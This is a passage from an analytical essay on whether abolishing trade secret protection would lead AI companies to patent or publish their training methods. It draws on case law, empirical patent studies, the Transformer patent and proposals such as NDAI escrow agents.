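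A valuable AI training method is hard to place. A trick that saves tens of millions of dollars is worth far more than the cost of a patent, and competitors will probably find it within a few years, long before a patent would expire. Both are reasons to patent the trick, if it is patentable. Companies that choose secrecy anyway may doubt that they could get a patent, or that it would be worth having. The second doubt is central to Ganglmair and Reimers's model, in which a patent helps its owner only if the owner can tell when somebody is infringing it, which is hard when the invention is a process that competitors carry out in private.

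Friedman and colleagues also considered making inventors choose between patenting an invention and losing all legal protection for it, which is close to what advocates of abolition want. They gave two reasons against it. One was that secrecy already carries a serious penalty. Somebody who uses an invention secretly for more than a year can no longer patent it, while a later inventor can, and may then shut the first one out of the market. This reason has become weaker since 1991 because Congress softened the penalty in the America Invents Act of 2011. A company that was using a method commercially, even in secret, well before somebody else applied for a patent can now often keep using it.

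Their other reason was that patents encourage wasteful races. Whoever is first gets the whole patent, even with a lead of one day, so companies may spend heavily to find something that would have been much cheaper to find two years later. A secret is worth little if others are about to discover the same thing, so inventors who rely on secrecy have less reason to rush. This argument partly applies to AI, because better hardware and research tools keep making experiments cheaper. But AI companies already race each other to release better models without relying much on patents, so secrecy may not prevent much waste.

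### Why a company cannot keep a secret first and patent it later

American law prevents a company from using a method secretly for years and then patenting it at the first sign of a leak, so the company has to choose between secrecy and a patent. Judge Reyna (2024) explained how the law prevents this in *Celanese International Corporation v. International Trade Commission*.

Celanese made an artificial sweetener, Ace-K, by a secret process in Europe and sold it in the United States. It applied for patents on the process in September 2016 and later accused a Chinese competitor, Jinhe, of importing sweetener made in the same way. The International Trade Commission found the patents invalid because Celanese had sold the sweetener more than a year before applying. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit agreed, even though customers could not learn the process from the product.

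This rule dates back to 1829, when the U.S. Supreme Court, in a case about making leather hose, worried that inventors would otherwise be rewarded for being slow to share their discoveries. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1946 that an inventor "must content himself with either secrecy, or legal monopoly". Celanese argued that the 2011 Act had changed the rule for secret processes, but Reyna found no sign that Congress had intended this. The Supreme Court declined to hear Celanese's appeal in April 2025.

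A court would probably apply the same rule to a company that trains a model by a secret method and sells access to it, although selling a model's answers differs somewhat from selling a sweetener. If so, the company would have one year after launch to apply for a patent. It would have to choose between a patent and secrecy before it knew how long the secret would last, and it could not switch to a patent after that year, even if an important employee resigned.

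For the same reason, repeal could not lead companies to patent methods they have already used commercially for more than a year. They have lost the right to patent those methods, so any new patents would have to cover newer ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a company discovers a method that earns it an extra $100 million a year as long as nobody else has it. After three years, something better replaces it. The company can patent the method or keep it secret.

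Let *h* be the chance that the secret gets out in any one year, with any leak taking effect at the start of the next year. The company is sure of the first year's profit. It has a chance of 1 − *h* of still having the secret in the second year, and (1 − *h*)² in the third. On average, secrecy is therefore worth, in millions of dollars:

100 × (1 + (1 − *h*) + (1 − *h*)²)

Suppose *h* is 0.2 under current law but would be 0.5 without legal protection, because employees could take the method to a competitor without fear of a lawsuit. Secrecy is then worth $244 million with protection and $175 million without it.

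A patent's value depends on how much of the exclusive profit it preserves, since competitors may find a way around it or infringe it undetected. A patent that preserves 70% of the profit is worth $210 million over the three years, and one that preserves 30% is worth $90 million.

| | Value of secrecy | Choice if a patent is worth $210m | Choice if a patent is worth $90m |
|---|---|---|---|
| With legal protection (*h* = 0.2) | $244m | Secrecy | Secrecy |
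| Without legal protection (*h* = 0.5) | $175m | Patent | Secrecy |

Repeal leads the company to publish a method it would otherwise have hidden, as supporters expect, if it can get the stronger patent. With the weaker patent, the company still chooses secrecy, and repeal only makes it poorer. Even if the secret were certain to get out after a year, the first year's lead would be worth $100 million, more than the weaker patent.

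With these figures, repeal changes the decision only if a patent would preserve between 58% and 81% of the profit. With or without repeal, the company chooses secrecy below that range and a patent above it. The result also depends on how much more easily secrets leak after repeal. If repeal raised *h* only to 0.3, perhaps because the company tightened its security, secrecy would be worth $219 million, still more than the stronger patent.

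The figures are invented, and the example leaves out the cost of patents, lawsuits and guards. It assumes that a leak destroys the whole profit at once, when competitors would probably need some months to use what they had learned. It counts the full value of the patent from the first day, although the patent office takes time to grant one, which matters for a method that lasts only three years. Part of *h* is the chance that a competitor finds the method independently, which no change in trade secret law would affect. A real company could also patent one part of a method and hide the rest. Most importantly, the example assumes that the company has already made its discovery. Repeal lowers the value of the method by 14% if the company switches to a patent and by 28% if it does not, and this might discourage the company from looking for the next one.

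### What happened when states strengthened the law

No American state has abolished trade secret protection in modern times, so there is no direct test of what abolition would do. But states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act in different years from 1981 onwards, and it usually strengthened protection. Economists can therefore compare companies in states where protection had just improved with companies in states that had not yet adopted the Act.

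In *Secrecy and Patents*, the economist Ivan Png (2017) studied 793 listed companies using data from 1984 to 1999. He scored each state's trade secret law from 0 to 1 on six points, such as how long an owner has to sue and whether merely acquiring a secret counts as misappropriation. Because big companies do research in several states, he gave each company an average score based on where its laboratories were. He then looked at how many patents each company applied for after its score changed, allowing for its research spending and nationwide trends.

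States may have adopted the Act for reasons connected with patenting, for example because local companies were already turning to secrecy. To try to separate the Act's effect from those reasons, Png used three other model laws that the same commission was recommending to states at around the same time. These concerned the legal definition of death, the registration of federal liens, and debtors who hide their assets. States that adopted them were also more likely to adopt the trade secrets Act, but none of the three should affect patents. Png therefore used only the changes in trade secret protection that he could predict from the adoption of these laws.

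With this method, Png estimates that the average increase in protection led to 38.6% fewer patent applications after one year. This large effect supports the claim that legal protection draws inventions away from patents. But the estimate only just passes the usual test of statistical significance, and it depends heavily on the three other laws. A plain comparison without them gives a fall of 6.9%, too small to distinguish from chance. Png prefers the larger figure because his tests suggest the plain comparison is biased. He also notes that his method relies more on companies in states such as Illinois, where several of these laws arrived close together, and less on companies in California.

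The effect also fades, with an estimated fall of 33% after two years, 25% after three, 13% after four and 6% after five. The later figures are too imprecise to rule out no effect. Png had predicted something like this. When protection improves, a company can quickly stop patenting some of its existing inventions. Over a longer period, better protection also makes more products worth launching, which leads to new patents. If this is right, the inventions that went secret in the first year stay secret, and patents on other inventions gradually offset the fall.

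The effect varied widely between companies. Electronics firms in the category that includes semiconductors cut their patent applications by an estimated 88%, while drug companies increased theirs by 26%, probably because competitors can analyse a drug chemically, so secrecy was never much use. Applications fell by 40% among companies that spent heavily on research and by about 4% among the rest. They fell by 70% among companies in states that were reluctant to enforce non-competes, and by about 1% where enforcement was stronger. A company that cannot stop its engineers from joining a competitor presumably gains more from a law that stops them from taking secrets along. AI companies in California spend heavily on research and cannot use non-competes, so they resemble the companies whose applications fell most, but Png's method is least informative about California.

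Nobody can count secrets directly, so Ganglmair and Reimers looked at which kinds of patents became rarer. A company can hide a process inside its factory, but it usually cannot hide how a product works from the people who buy it. If stronger protection encourages secrecy, patents on processes should fall by more than patents on products. The researchers classified about 1.45 million American patents, filed from 1976 to 2008, by the wording of their claims, and used Png's scores to measure the strength of each state's law.

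The share of patents that covered a process fell slightly. It was about 42.3% before the states adopted the Act, and the average strengthening of the law reduced it by about 0.9 percentage points, or 2.2% of the original share. This fall does not seem to be due to chance. When Ganglmair and Reimers randomly shuffled the adoption dates among the states a thousand times, only about 25 shuffles produced a fall as large. They also found no change in the years just before a state adopted the Act, so the states do not seem to have been reacting to a shift in patenting that was already under way.

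The fall was largest among individual inventors (5.9%), smaller among small firms (1.6%), and too small to distinguish from zero among large firms. It appeared in fields such as chemicals and materials, where one patent often covers a whole invention, but not in complex technologies such as telecommunications and semiconductors, where companies tend to combine patents with secrets. A frontier AI company is a large firm in a complex field, so this study gives less reason to expect a response than Png's does.

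The two studies appear to disagree about large companies and electronics because they measured different things. If a semiconductor company stopped patenting half of its processes and half of its products, Png would record a large fall in its patents, but Ganglmair and Reimers would record no change, because the share of process patents would stay the same. Ganglmair and Reimers's estimate shows only how much more processes were affected than products, so it is a poor guide to how many inventions companies kept secret instead of patenting.

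Ganglmair and Reimers also used a simulation to test whether stronger trade secret protection benefits society overall. When research was cheap, stronger protection did harm, because companies would have done the research anyway and others lost the chance to build on it. When the average project cost 80% of its expected value, stronger protection helped, because more projects went ahead. The second result may not apply to frontier AI research, even though that research is very expensive. The simulation relies on assumed figures, such as how much patents get in the way of later inventors, and a good idea for training an expensive frontier model may come from a small experiment.

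### Can the evidence be run in reverse?

Even if it were valid to reverse these results to predict how much patenting would rise after repeal, the predictions would range too widely to be much use for planning a policy. Undoing a fall of 38.6% would take a rise of 63%, while undoing a fall of 6.9% would take a rise of about 7%.

The state evidence may not predict the effect of a thorough repeal. Judges in many states already protected trade secrets to some extent before the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, and the score for legal protection rose by only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the average company in Png's sample. A thorough repeal would also remove the protection judges created, a bigger change than most of these companies experienced, so it might produce a bigger response than the state evidence suggests.

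On the other hand, it is easier to move from patents to secrecy than back. Any company can stop applying for patents, but to start, it needs an invention that qualifies, and it must apply before it has sold the results for more than a year. The inventions that companies stopped patenting in the 1980s were, almost by definition, patentable, but nobody knows how many of AI companies' secrets are.

Repeal could also reduce the number of inventions. In separate work, Png found that the uniform Act led larger companies and those in high-technology industries to spend more on research. If repeal had the opposite effect, some of the extra patents in the first year or two would be offset by fewer patents later. The fading effect in his patent study suggests that this offset could be large within five years.

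The companies in these studies were also responding to state laws, before anyone was selling large language models. Repeal would probably be national, so a company could not escape it by moving a laboratory to another state. Evidence on a related doctrine, inevitable disclosure, gives little help. Some courts accept this doctrine, which lets an employer keep a former employee out of a job where they could hardly avoid using the employer's secrets. According to Png, researchers have found it associated with more patenting or less, depending on the companies they study and how they measure the law.

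The closest thing to a test of what happens when secrecy weakens comes from nineteenth-century chemistry. The periodic table and better methods of analysis made it easier to work out how a competitor had made a chemical, so secrecy became less reliable. In a 2012 study, the economic historian Petra Moser found that chemical inventors then turned to patents. This fits the argument for abolition well, but as Png points out, the periodic table also made patents more attractive, because it made chemical inventions easier to describe in them. Repealing trade secret law would make secrets harder to keep without making patents on AI methods any easier to write or enforce.

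## Would AI methods be patented, and would the patents teach anything?

Repeal can lead a company to disclose an AI method in a patent only if the company can get the patent and expects it to be worth having. Companies have several reasons to doubt this, some stronger than others. The public also gains little from a patent if readers learn nothing from it.

### Does the law allow patents on AI methods?

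American courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, which include mathematics. Machine learning is largely mathematics carried out on a computer, so courts may treat AI methods as abstract ideas. In *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down patents on using a computer as a middleman in financial trades to reduce the risk that one side fails to pay. Judges have since applied a two-step test to each claim (a numbered sentence at the end of a patent that defines what the owner can stop others from doing). They first ask whether the claim is directed to an abstract idea. If it is, they ask whether it adds an "inventive concept", meaning something more than carrying out the idea on an ordinary computer.

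The Federal Circuit first applied this test to machine learning in April 2025, in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*. Recentive's four patents covered using machine learning to schedule live events and to choose which programmes a broadcaster shows in each area. The court held them invalid because they applied established machine learning methods to a new kind of data without explaining any improvement to the methods. It added that machine learning "may lead to patent-eligible improvements in technology", according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025).

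In July 2026 the same court reached a similar result in *Dental Monitoring v. Align*, which concerned software that checks photographs of teeth. One claim required a neural network trained on more than 1,000 labelled dental images. The judges regarded this as a normal part of machine learning, and the patents listed suitable existing networks, including some from Google and Microsoft. The ruling does not bind later panels, but Sterne Kessler's *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine Learning* predicts that its reasoning will remain influential.

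Neither case involved a new way of training models, which is what an AI laboratory would most want to protect, but *Ex parte Desjardins* did. Google's DeepMind had applied to patent a way of training one model on a series of tasks while preventing catastrophic forgetting, in which a model forgets earlier tasks as it learns new ones. In March 2025 the appeal board of the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) rejected the application as an abstract mathematical algorithm, although the examiner had not raised that objection. In July the board refused to reconsider, citing *Recentive* (Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins* (2025)). In September a review panel led by the USPTO's new director, John Squires, overturned the rejection. Squires warned that the board's reasoning equated all machine learning with unpatentable algorithms and would exclude many AI inventions from patent protection (IPWatchdog's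 *Squires’ Application of Section 101 in Ex parte Desjardins Bodes Well* (2025)).

The Office made the decision binding on its own appeal board in November 2025. In *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, issued a month later, deputy commissioner for patents Charles Kim (2025) told examiners how to apply it. The application must describe an improvement in enough detail for a skilled reader to recognise it, and the claim must include the steps that produce it. Merely asserting that the model works better is not enough. DeepMind's method passed because it preserved what the model had learned, needed less storage and made the system simpler.

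Examiners' rejections have become somewhat easier to overturn. Borella and DeGroft (2026) examined 977 appeals from 2025 in which an examiner had rejected an application as an abstract idea or other ineligible subject matter. The board upheld 88.3% of the rejections in the first nine months of the year and 75.4% in the last three. In the division that handles computer architecture and software, it upheld 48.3% in the last three months, compared with between 75% and 86% in earlier years. One quarter is a short period and these appeals involve many inventions besides AI, but the change is large and began just when Squires took over.

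But the courts do not have to follow the Office, and a company that sues an infringer has to defend its patent in court. The Supreme Court declined to hear Recentive's appeal in December 2025. It refused two more petitions about the Federal Circuit's approach to computer-related inventions in November 2026 (Brachmann (2026), in *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*). Sidney Wright, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, concludes that current law does not allow patents on much of what gives AI companies a competitive advantage, including model architectures and tuning methods. This seems too pessimistic, because the patents that failed in court mostly covered uses of somebody else's machine learning on a new problem, whereas a frontier laboratory improves the machine learning itself.

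The European Patent Office excludes mathematical methods and computer programs only "as such", and an invention that uses a computer avoids this exclusion. But when the office decides whether an invention is obvious, it counts only the features that help to solve a technical problem. Analysing medical images counts as technical, but classifying documents by their content generally does not. In 2022 one of the office's appeal boards refused Mitsubishi a patent on a neural network with fewer connections, because the application did not tie the network to a particular technical use. Europe may therefore be a better place than the United States to patent a dental application, but a worse one to patent a training method that works for any task. A company that trains general language models cannot count on getting the same patent in both.

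An eligible method must also be new and not obvious. The panel in *Desjardins* left in place a separate rejection for obviousness, as Barnes & Thornburg's *New Eyes on AI* notes, so winning on eligibility did not by itself give DeepMind a patent. Obviousness may be a bigger problem than eligibility for many algorithmic secrets. In the earlier example, a company cuts its training costs by a tenth by changing the order of its data. Researchers have experimented with data order for many years, so an examiner could well decide that one more ordering is obvious to try, however much money it saves.

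### How would the owner catch an infringer?

If the company does patent its data-ordering trick, a rival could copy it inside its own data centre and sell only the finished model's answers, which would look much the same whatever order the data came in. Barnes & Thornburg raises this difficulty of detecting copying for training patents in general. In *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy*, Hrdy credits Ken Corsello with the point that if outsiders cannot readily discover an algorithm, which is what makes it a trade secret, the owner of a patent on it will probably struggle to discover who is using it.

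A patent owner can demand to see a rival's code once a lawsuit is under way, but needs reasonable grounds to start one. Congress has made infringement easier to prove for some manufacturing patents. If a product was probably made by the patented process, and the owner has made a reasonable effort to find out and failed, the accused company has to prove that it used a different process. This rule probably does not help with AI. In *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), the Federal Circuit held that a related rule, on importing goods made by a patented process, covers physical goods and not information, and a trained model looks more like information. An American patent also does not cover training done entirely abroad, so a foreign laboratory might use the method at home and sell the model's answers to Americans.

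Some infringement is easier to see. A company that releases its model's weights also reveals the architecture, since nobody can run the model without it. Researchers also reveal methods in papers and talks, or when they change jobs. If abolition made NDAs unenforceable, it might help patent owners, because a rival's former employee could then tell them how the rival trains its models. But a company deciding whether to apply for a patent cannot rely on such disclosures.

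The difficulty of detecting infringement is probably the most serious obstacle to patenting AI methods. A patent application gives rivals instructions for the method, and if the owner cannot catch them using it, patenting it is worse than keeping it secret and hardly better than giving it away. In the worked example in the previous section, a patent that preserved less than 58% of a method's profit was not worth choosing even after repeal, and a patent on a hidden training method could easily preserve less than that.

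### How long does a patent take?

The USPTO publishes a patent application after eighteen months and usually takes even longer to grant the patent. According to Rosa's *Ex Parte Desjardins Bolsters Patent Eligibility for AI Related Inventions*, DeepMind's application in *Desjardins* dates from January 2019. More than six years later, the Office was still deciding whether this kind of method was eligible for a patent. Wright argues that the patent process often outlasts the commercial life of the technology.

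The delay matters to the company because it normally cannot sue anyone until it has the patent, and to the public because several generations of models come out in eighteen months. A company can also avoid disclosure altogether by withdrawing its application in time to stop the Office from publishing it. It could therefore file on many methods, wait to see which ones rivals overtake, and withdraw those applications. An applicant that does not seek patents abroad can ask the Office not to publish its application unless the patent is granted.

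However, some AI methods stay in use much longer than the eighteen months it takes for a patent application to be published. The Transformer is still in use more than nine years after Google filed for a patent on it. A company can also publish a paper the day after it files without losing its claim to the invention. The delay is therefore a problem mainly with the companies that repeal is supposed to affect, those that would rather not publish and apply for a patent only because secrecy has become too risky.

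### Who is the inventor when AI did the work?

Only a human being can be an inventor under American patent law, as the Federal Circuit held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), but this does not rule out inventions made with the help of AI. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and bases inventorship on whether a person conceived the invention. Conception requires "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand", and not just a goal or a research plan.

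Suppose a researcher asks a team of AI agents to find a cheaper way to train a model, and they find one that works. She supplied only the goal, so it is hard to see what she conceived. If she had proposed the method and used the agents to write the code and run the tests, she would almost certainly be the inventor. Much AI research will fall between these two cases. For example, she might have picked one of forty methods the agents suggested and then changed it.

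The Office generally presumes that the people named on an application are the inventors, so a company could get a patent even when that is doubtful. The patent could still fail in court, because judges have not yet said whether they accept the Office's approach. The law firm Nixon Peabody, whose advice appears in 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), warns that companies accused of infringement may argue that AI made the invention, and that one claim without a human inventor could invalidate the whole patent, including claims to which people did contribute. The firm advises companies to keep records of what their researchers asked the AI to do, and to consider secrecy if they cannot clearly identify a human inventor.

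Patent law requires a human inventor, but trade secret law, as Hrdy points out, does not. If trade secret protection were repealed, a method that AI agents devised on their own would have neither kind of protection, and its owner could only try to hide it. As AI does more of the research, the argument that abolition would lead owners to patent their methods will apply to a smaller share of discoveries, unless legislatures also change the rule on inventors.

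### Do researchers learn from patents?

Patent examiners do not test whether a skilled reader could build an invention from its patent, and the inventor need not have built it. Janet Freilich's *Prophetic Patents* (2019) estimated that about 17% of the examples in chemistry and biology patents describe experiments that nobody had carried out. American law also requires inventors to disclose the best way they know of using the invention, but since 2011 courts cannot invalidate a patent for leaving this out. Some engineers avoid reading patents because a company that knowingly infringes one may have to pay up to three times the damages.

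Some researchers do learn from patents. Lisa Larrimore Ouellette surveyed 211 nanotechnology researchers for *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?* (2012). About 64% had read patents, and of those who had read them for scientific rather than legal reasons, about 60% had found useful technical information. Others complained that patents were confusing, unreliable or out of date, or that they repeated what was already in journals. Researchers may also find useful information in a patent without being able to reproduce the invention, which is a much higher standard.

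Better evidence comes from changes in how easily people could read patents. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) studied the opening of patent libraries in American cities between 1975 and 1997, before most people could search patents online. After a library opened, local patenting rose by 8% to 20% relative to similar areas that had other government libraries.

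The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 provided another test. Until it took effect in late 2000, the USPTO published only the patents it granted. The Act introduced publication eighteen months after filing, which made most American patents public about two years sooner. In *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2023), Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu compared these patents with European patents on the same inventions, which were already published after eighteen months. After the change, later inventors cited the American patents more often and sooner. Patents on very similar inventions also overlapped less, which suggests that companies used the earlier publication to avoid repeating each other's work.

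These studies support the patent bargain, since they show that disclosure in patents has real effects and that its timing matters. But they measure those effects mostly through further patents and cover all kinds of technology, whereas AI researchers rely much more on papers, preprints and shared code than on patents.

### The Transformer patent and the Transformer paper

Google both patented the Transformer and published a paper on it, so we can compare the two. It first filed for the patent in May 2017, about three weeks before *Attention Is All You Need* appeared. The patent application became public in November 2018, and the patent was granted in October 2019.

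| | Paper | Patent |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the network | Described in full, with formulas | Described in similar detail |
| Training data | Two public sets of translated sentences, with their sizes | No particular dataset |
| Hardware and time | Eight graphics chips, 3.5 days for the larger model | Left out |
| Training settings | Exact values, including how the learning rate rises and falls | Standard techniques, without the values |
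| Results | Scores against earlier systems and for a range of variants | An assertion of state-of-the-art translation, without scores |
| Code | A link to it | Left out |
| What Google owns | Left out | Set out in the claims |

A skilled engineer could probably have built a Transformer from the patent alone, which is all the law requires. But she would have had to find the training settings herself, and early Transformers often failed to train if the learning rate was wrong at the start. She would also have had little reason to try, because the patent had no test scores to distinguish it from hundreds of others for supposedly better neural networks. The paper contained almost everything that made other researchers take the idea seriously.

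The delay matters even more. If Google had patented the Transformer architecture and published nothing else, outsiders would have first read about it in November 2018, about seventeen months after the paper came out, and in a much less useful form. By then, OpenAI had released its first GPT model and Google had released BERT, an influential language model. Both teams had learned about the Transformer from the paper. Publishing it only in a patent would still have been far better than keeping it secret.

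### Why AI companies patent anyway

Companies file many AI patents despite these obstacles, which suggests that they find the patents worth having. *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (Esfandiari, 2026) reports IFI CLAIMS figures showing that the number of AI patents granted worldwide in a year passed 100,000 for the first time. Patenting also rose by 530% among the academics who moved to industry in the study by Akcigit and colleagues. Applications may soon become cheaper to prepare as well. In Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, current and former lawyers at Google and Meta report that experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted applications to human ones in blind tests.

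Companies can use these patents without first catching a rival infringing them. A start-up can show them to investors, and a large company can license them in bulk or keep them for defence. If a competitor sues it for infringement, it can countersue over any of its own patents that the competitor infringes, which discourages both sides from suing first. OpenAI announced in 2024 that it would use its patents only defensively. Google also holds a patent on dropout, a technique in which a network randomly ignores some of its units during training so that it does not just memorise the data. Thousands of companies have used dropout and Transformers, and Google is not publicly known to have sued any of them over these patents.

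This evidence shows that AI companies can get patents on core methods and see some value in them. It is weaker evidence that they would patent what they now hide. Google published papers on the Transformer and dropout, and DeepMind researchers described their method for avoiding catastrophic forgetting in a 2017 paper, so these patents added to publication rather than replacing secrecy. Many of the 100,000 patents probably cover uses of AI in particular products, such as cars or medical devices. We can't tell from a patent count how many frontier training methods companies chose not to patent. Patents are also most useful for defence when they cover things a competitor visibly does, which excludes most of what happens in training.

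### Which secrets could move into patents?

Of the six kinds of secret described at the start, three have almost no chance of being patented. Model weights are numbers that a computer produced, not a method that somebody invented. A patent must cover something useful, and a list of failed experiments describes things that do not work. The fact that a model has reached some capability is a result, and a company can patent only a particular way of achieving it.

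A company could patent a method that its training code carries out, but the patent would not have to include the code, which is often what another researcher would most like to have. A data mixture is a weaker candidate for a patent. After *Dental Monitoring*, choosing suitable training data is unlikely to make a claim eligible in court, although an unusual procedure for filtering or generating data might count as a technical improvement. Even with a patent, the owner would have great trouble proving that a rival had used the same mixture or procedure.

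Architecture and training ideas have the best chance of being patented, and they are also what advocates of more open research most hope to see. A new architecture is a good candidate if a person devised it, it will stay useful for years, and rivals are likely to reveal it by releasing their weights. But many of the algorithmic secrets that companies now guard are probably closer to small training tricks that work for a year inside a closed data centre. These are poor candidates for patents, which weakens the argument for abolition.

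## Would companies publish more, or hide their work better?

After repeal, a company that cannot usefully patent a training method might publish it, since a secret it cannot defend in court is worth less. Or it might spend more on self-help secrecy, which means protecting information with practical measures, such as access controls, rather than the threat of a lawsuit. Several legal scholars expect companies to hide more. Some even argue that trade secret law makes companies more open than they would otherwise be.

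### Why a law that protects secrets might reduce secrecy

Lemley (2008), in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, assumes that companies will protect valuable information whether or not the law does. Being able to sue people who take it lets companies be fairly relaxed about who sees it. Without that option, they put up barriers, tell fewer people and avoid working with outsiders.

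Lemley's main example is a 1970 court case. Photographers flew over a chemical plant that du Pont was building, before the roof was on, and took pictures that could reveal a secret process. Flying there and using a camera were both legal, but the court still treated taking the pictures as misappropriation. Du Pont could have put a temporary roof over the site, but the court called that an "enormous expense". Lemley argues that if du Pont had lost, companies in its position might have started building such roofs, spending a lot of money without sharing any knowledge.

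Lemley also thinks suing is usually cheaper than guarding secrets, because a company has to guard every secret but only has to sue when somebody takes one. He admits in a footnote that a single fence can sometimes protect many secrets at once. That may be the normal case at an AI laboratory, where the same guards and access controls cover all the research.

The evidence comes mostly from places where companies could not rely on the courts. Lemley cites a 1990 book by Robert Sherwood on business practices in Mexico and Brazil. Companies there hesitated to let an outside manufacturer use a secret process, even if the manufacturer could use it more efficiently. They built walls, hired armed guards, and gave jobs to relatives rather than to more capable strangers. Risch (2007), in *Why Do We Have Trade Secrets?*, describes a client whose new development centre in China had fingerprint scanners,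 almost no internet access, filters on outgoing email and disabled disk drives. The company took none of these measures in the United States, and Risch says the only difference was that it did not expect it could enforce its rights in China.

These examples are suggestive, but there are few of them, and companies in all three countries may have had other reasons to worry about theft. One of Lemley's examples points the other way. American cereal makers hide new products, even running their own machine shops, to gain a few months' lead. Trade secret law can cover a recipe that is not yet on sale, so these companies apparently take such precautions even when they could sue over a theft.

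A bigger problem with applying the argument to AI research is that the disclosure Lemley says trade secret law encourages is mostly disclosure in confidence, to employees, suppliers and possible buyers. A student who wants to know how a frontier model works learns nothing when a company shares its methods among its own staff. Lemley gives good reasons to expect companies to share less internally after repeal, but this doesn't mean that the law makes them publish more now.

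He is also more cautious about inventions that a company could either patent or hide, and calls the law's overall effect on them ambiguous. The law saves some companies the cost of guards and walls, but may lead others to choose secrecy over patents. If nobody can work out an invention from the product, as with most AI training methods, he expects companies to hide it with or without the law.

### Arrow's paradox

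Suppose somebody offers to sell you an idea for $1 million. You can't tell whether it is worth the money until you hear it, but once you have, you no longer need to pay. Lemley calls this Arrow's Information Paradox, after the economist Kenneth Arrow, who described it in 1962. Without some protection, the owner of an idea may never show it to the person who could make the best use of it.

An NDA is one solution to this problem. The buyer promises not to use or reveal the idea without paying, then looks at it and decides whether to buy. But buyers often refuse to sign before they know what they are promising not to use, since they may already be working on something similar. Lemley notes that venture capitalists and Hollywood executives are notorious for refusing. Trade secret law can help in these cases, because a court may find that the two sides were dealing in confidence even if nobody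 signed anything.

The paradox does seem to prevent some deals. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2009 study of 1,600 start-ups looking for funding, which found that many partnerships never formed, partly because founders feared imitation. But venture capitalists refuse to sign NDAs and still hear plenty of pitches. Reputation is probably part of the reason, since an investor who stole ideas would soon stop hearing good ones.

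In AI, the problem would mainly affect a small company that wants to sell a training method to a large one. If only trade secret law were repealed, the small company could still ask for an NDA. If courts also stopped enforcing NDAs, a buyer could hear a two-sentence explanation of the method and use it without paying. The small company might then patent the method before offering it, sell the whole company, or keep the method for its own products. The paradox would affect frontier laboratories less, because they mostly use their methods in their own models rather than sell them.

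### Replacing the promise with hardware

Stephenson and colleagues propose an NDAI agreement, a technical way around the paradox. The seller and the buyer each send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that should keep its contents secret even from the computer's owner. The seller's agent shows the idea to the buyer's agent, which has a spending limit, and the two bargain over a price. If both accept, the system releases the idea to the buyer and the money to the seller. Otherwise it deletes everything, so the buyer's agent cannot reveal the idea.

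In their model, the buyer and seller split the gains from a deal equally. Suppose an idea would be worth $100 million with the buyer's help but $40 million if the seller developed it alone. The deal adds $60 million, so the buyer pays $70 million and each side gains $30 million. With no protection, the seller would keep the idea secret and earn $40 million, and the buyer would get nothing.

Real hardware is not perfectly secure, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several providers, who could read it only by working together. Say *k* providers would have to collude, each has a chance *p* of being caught, and each pays a penalty *C* if anyone is caught. Stealing the secret does not pay as long as its value is at most:

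*kC* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ) / (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If the penalty is $10 million and the chance of being caught is one half, a single provider can be trusted with a secret worth up to $10 million, and three providers can be trusted with a secret worth up to $210 million. AI agents can also make mistakes, such as paying too much, but the buyer's spending limit and the seller's right to refuse a price keep most of these mistakes affordable.

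This is a theoretical model, and it would be hard to use for AI research. The buyer's agent may not be able to tell whether a training method works without an expensive training run inside the sealed hardware. After the deal, the buyer's engineers know the method and can take it to their next employer. The system doesn't stop the seller's own staff from doing the same. But it could still be used if NDAs were banned, because it doesn't rely on a court to enforce a promise. If it worked well, companies could buy and sell secrets privately after abolition, which would give them one less reason to publish.

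### Do AI companies still need the law to keep secrets?

Lemley assumes that secrecy is expensive without legal help. Fromer (2019), in *Machines as the New Oompa-Loompas*, argues that computing has made it cheap. In Roald Dahl's novel, Willy Wonka dismisses his staff because of spies and replaces them with Oompa-Loompas, who never leave the factory. Fromer thinks technology companies now use computers to keep secrets in the same way.

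Software companies used to send customers a copy of the program, which an expert could partly decode. When a company runs its software on its own servers, customers see only their inputs and the outputs. With machine learning, the most valuable parts are the data and the trained model, and both can stay on those servers. Automation removes another source of leaks, because fewer employees know the work and could take that knowledge to a competitor. This matters more as AI does more of the research.

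Fromer worries that trade secret law is stronger than it was meant to be. Competitors could always take a product apart, discover the same thing themselves, or hire people with experience, which kept secrets from lasting forever. If technology prevents this, a company gets legal protection for secrets that are already very hard to uncover. She concludes that the law now encourages secrecy too much in this industry.

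She probably overstates how hard it has become to discover AI secrets independently or through reverse engineering. Rival laboratories often work on the same problems and can find the same solutions. Camilla Hrdy writes in a Rutgers University post that several experts laughed in 2023 when she asked whether ChatGPT could be reverse engineered, but that partial reverse engineering now seems possible. OpenAI's terms of use limit such attempts, according to a Rutgers summary of her research. Repealing trade secret law would leave those terms in place.

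In *Secrecy is Dead*, Bambauer (2016) takes almost the opposite view to Fromer's. He expects companies to depend more on trade secret law because their own defences keep failing. Hackers can break into company networks, and employees carry phones that can photograph a document and send it anywhere. He cites Ivan Png's finding that 75% of misappropriation cases involve current or former employees.

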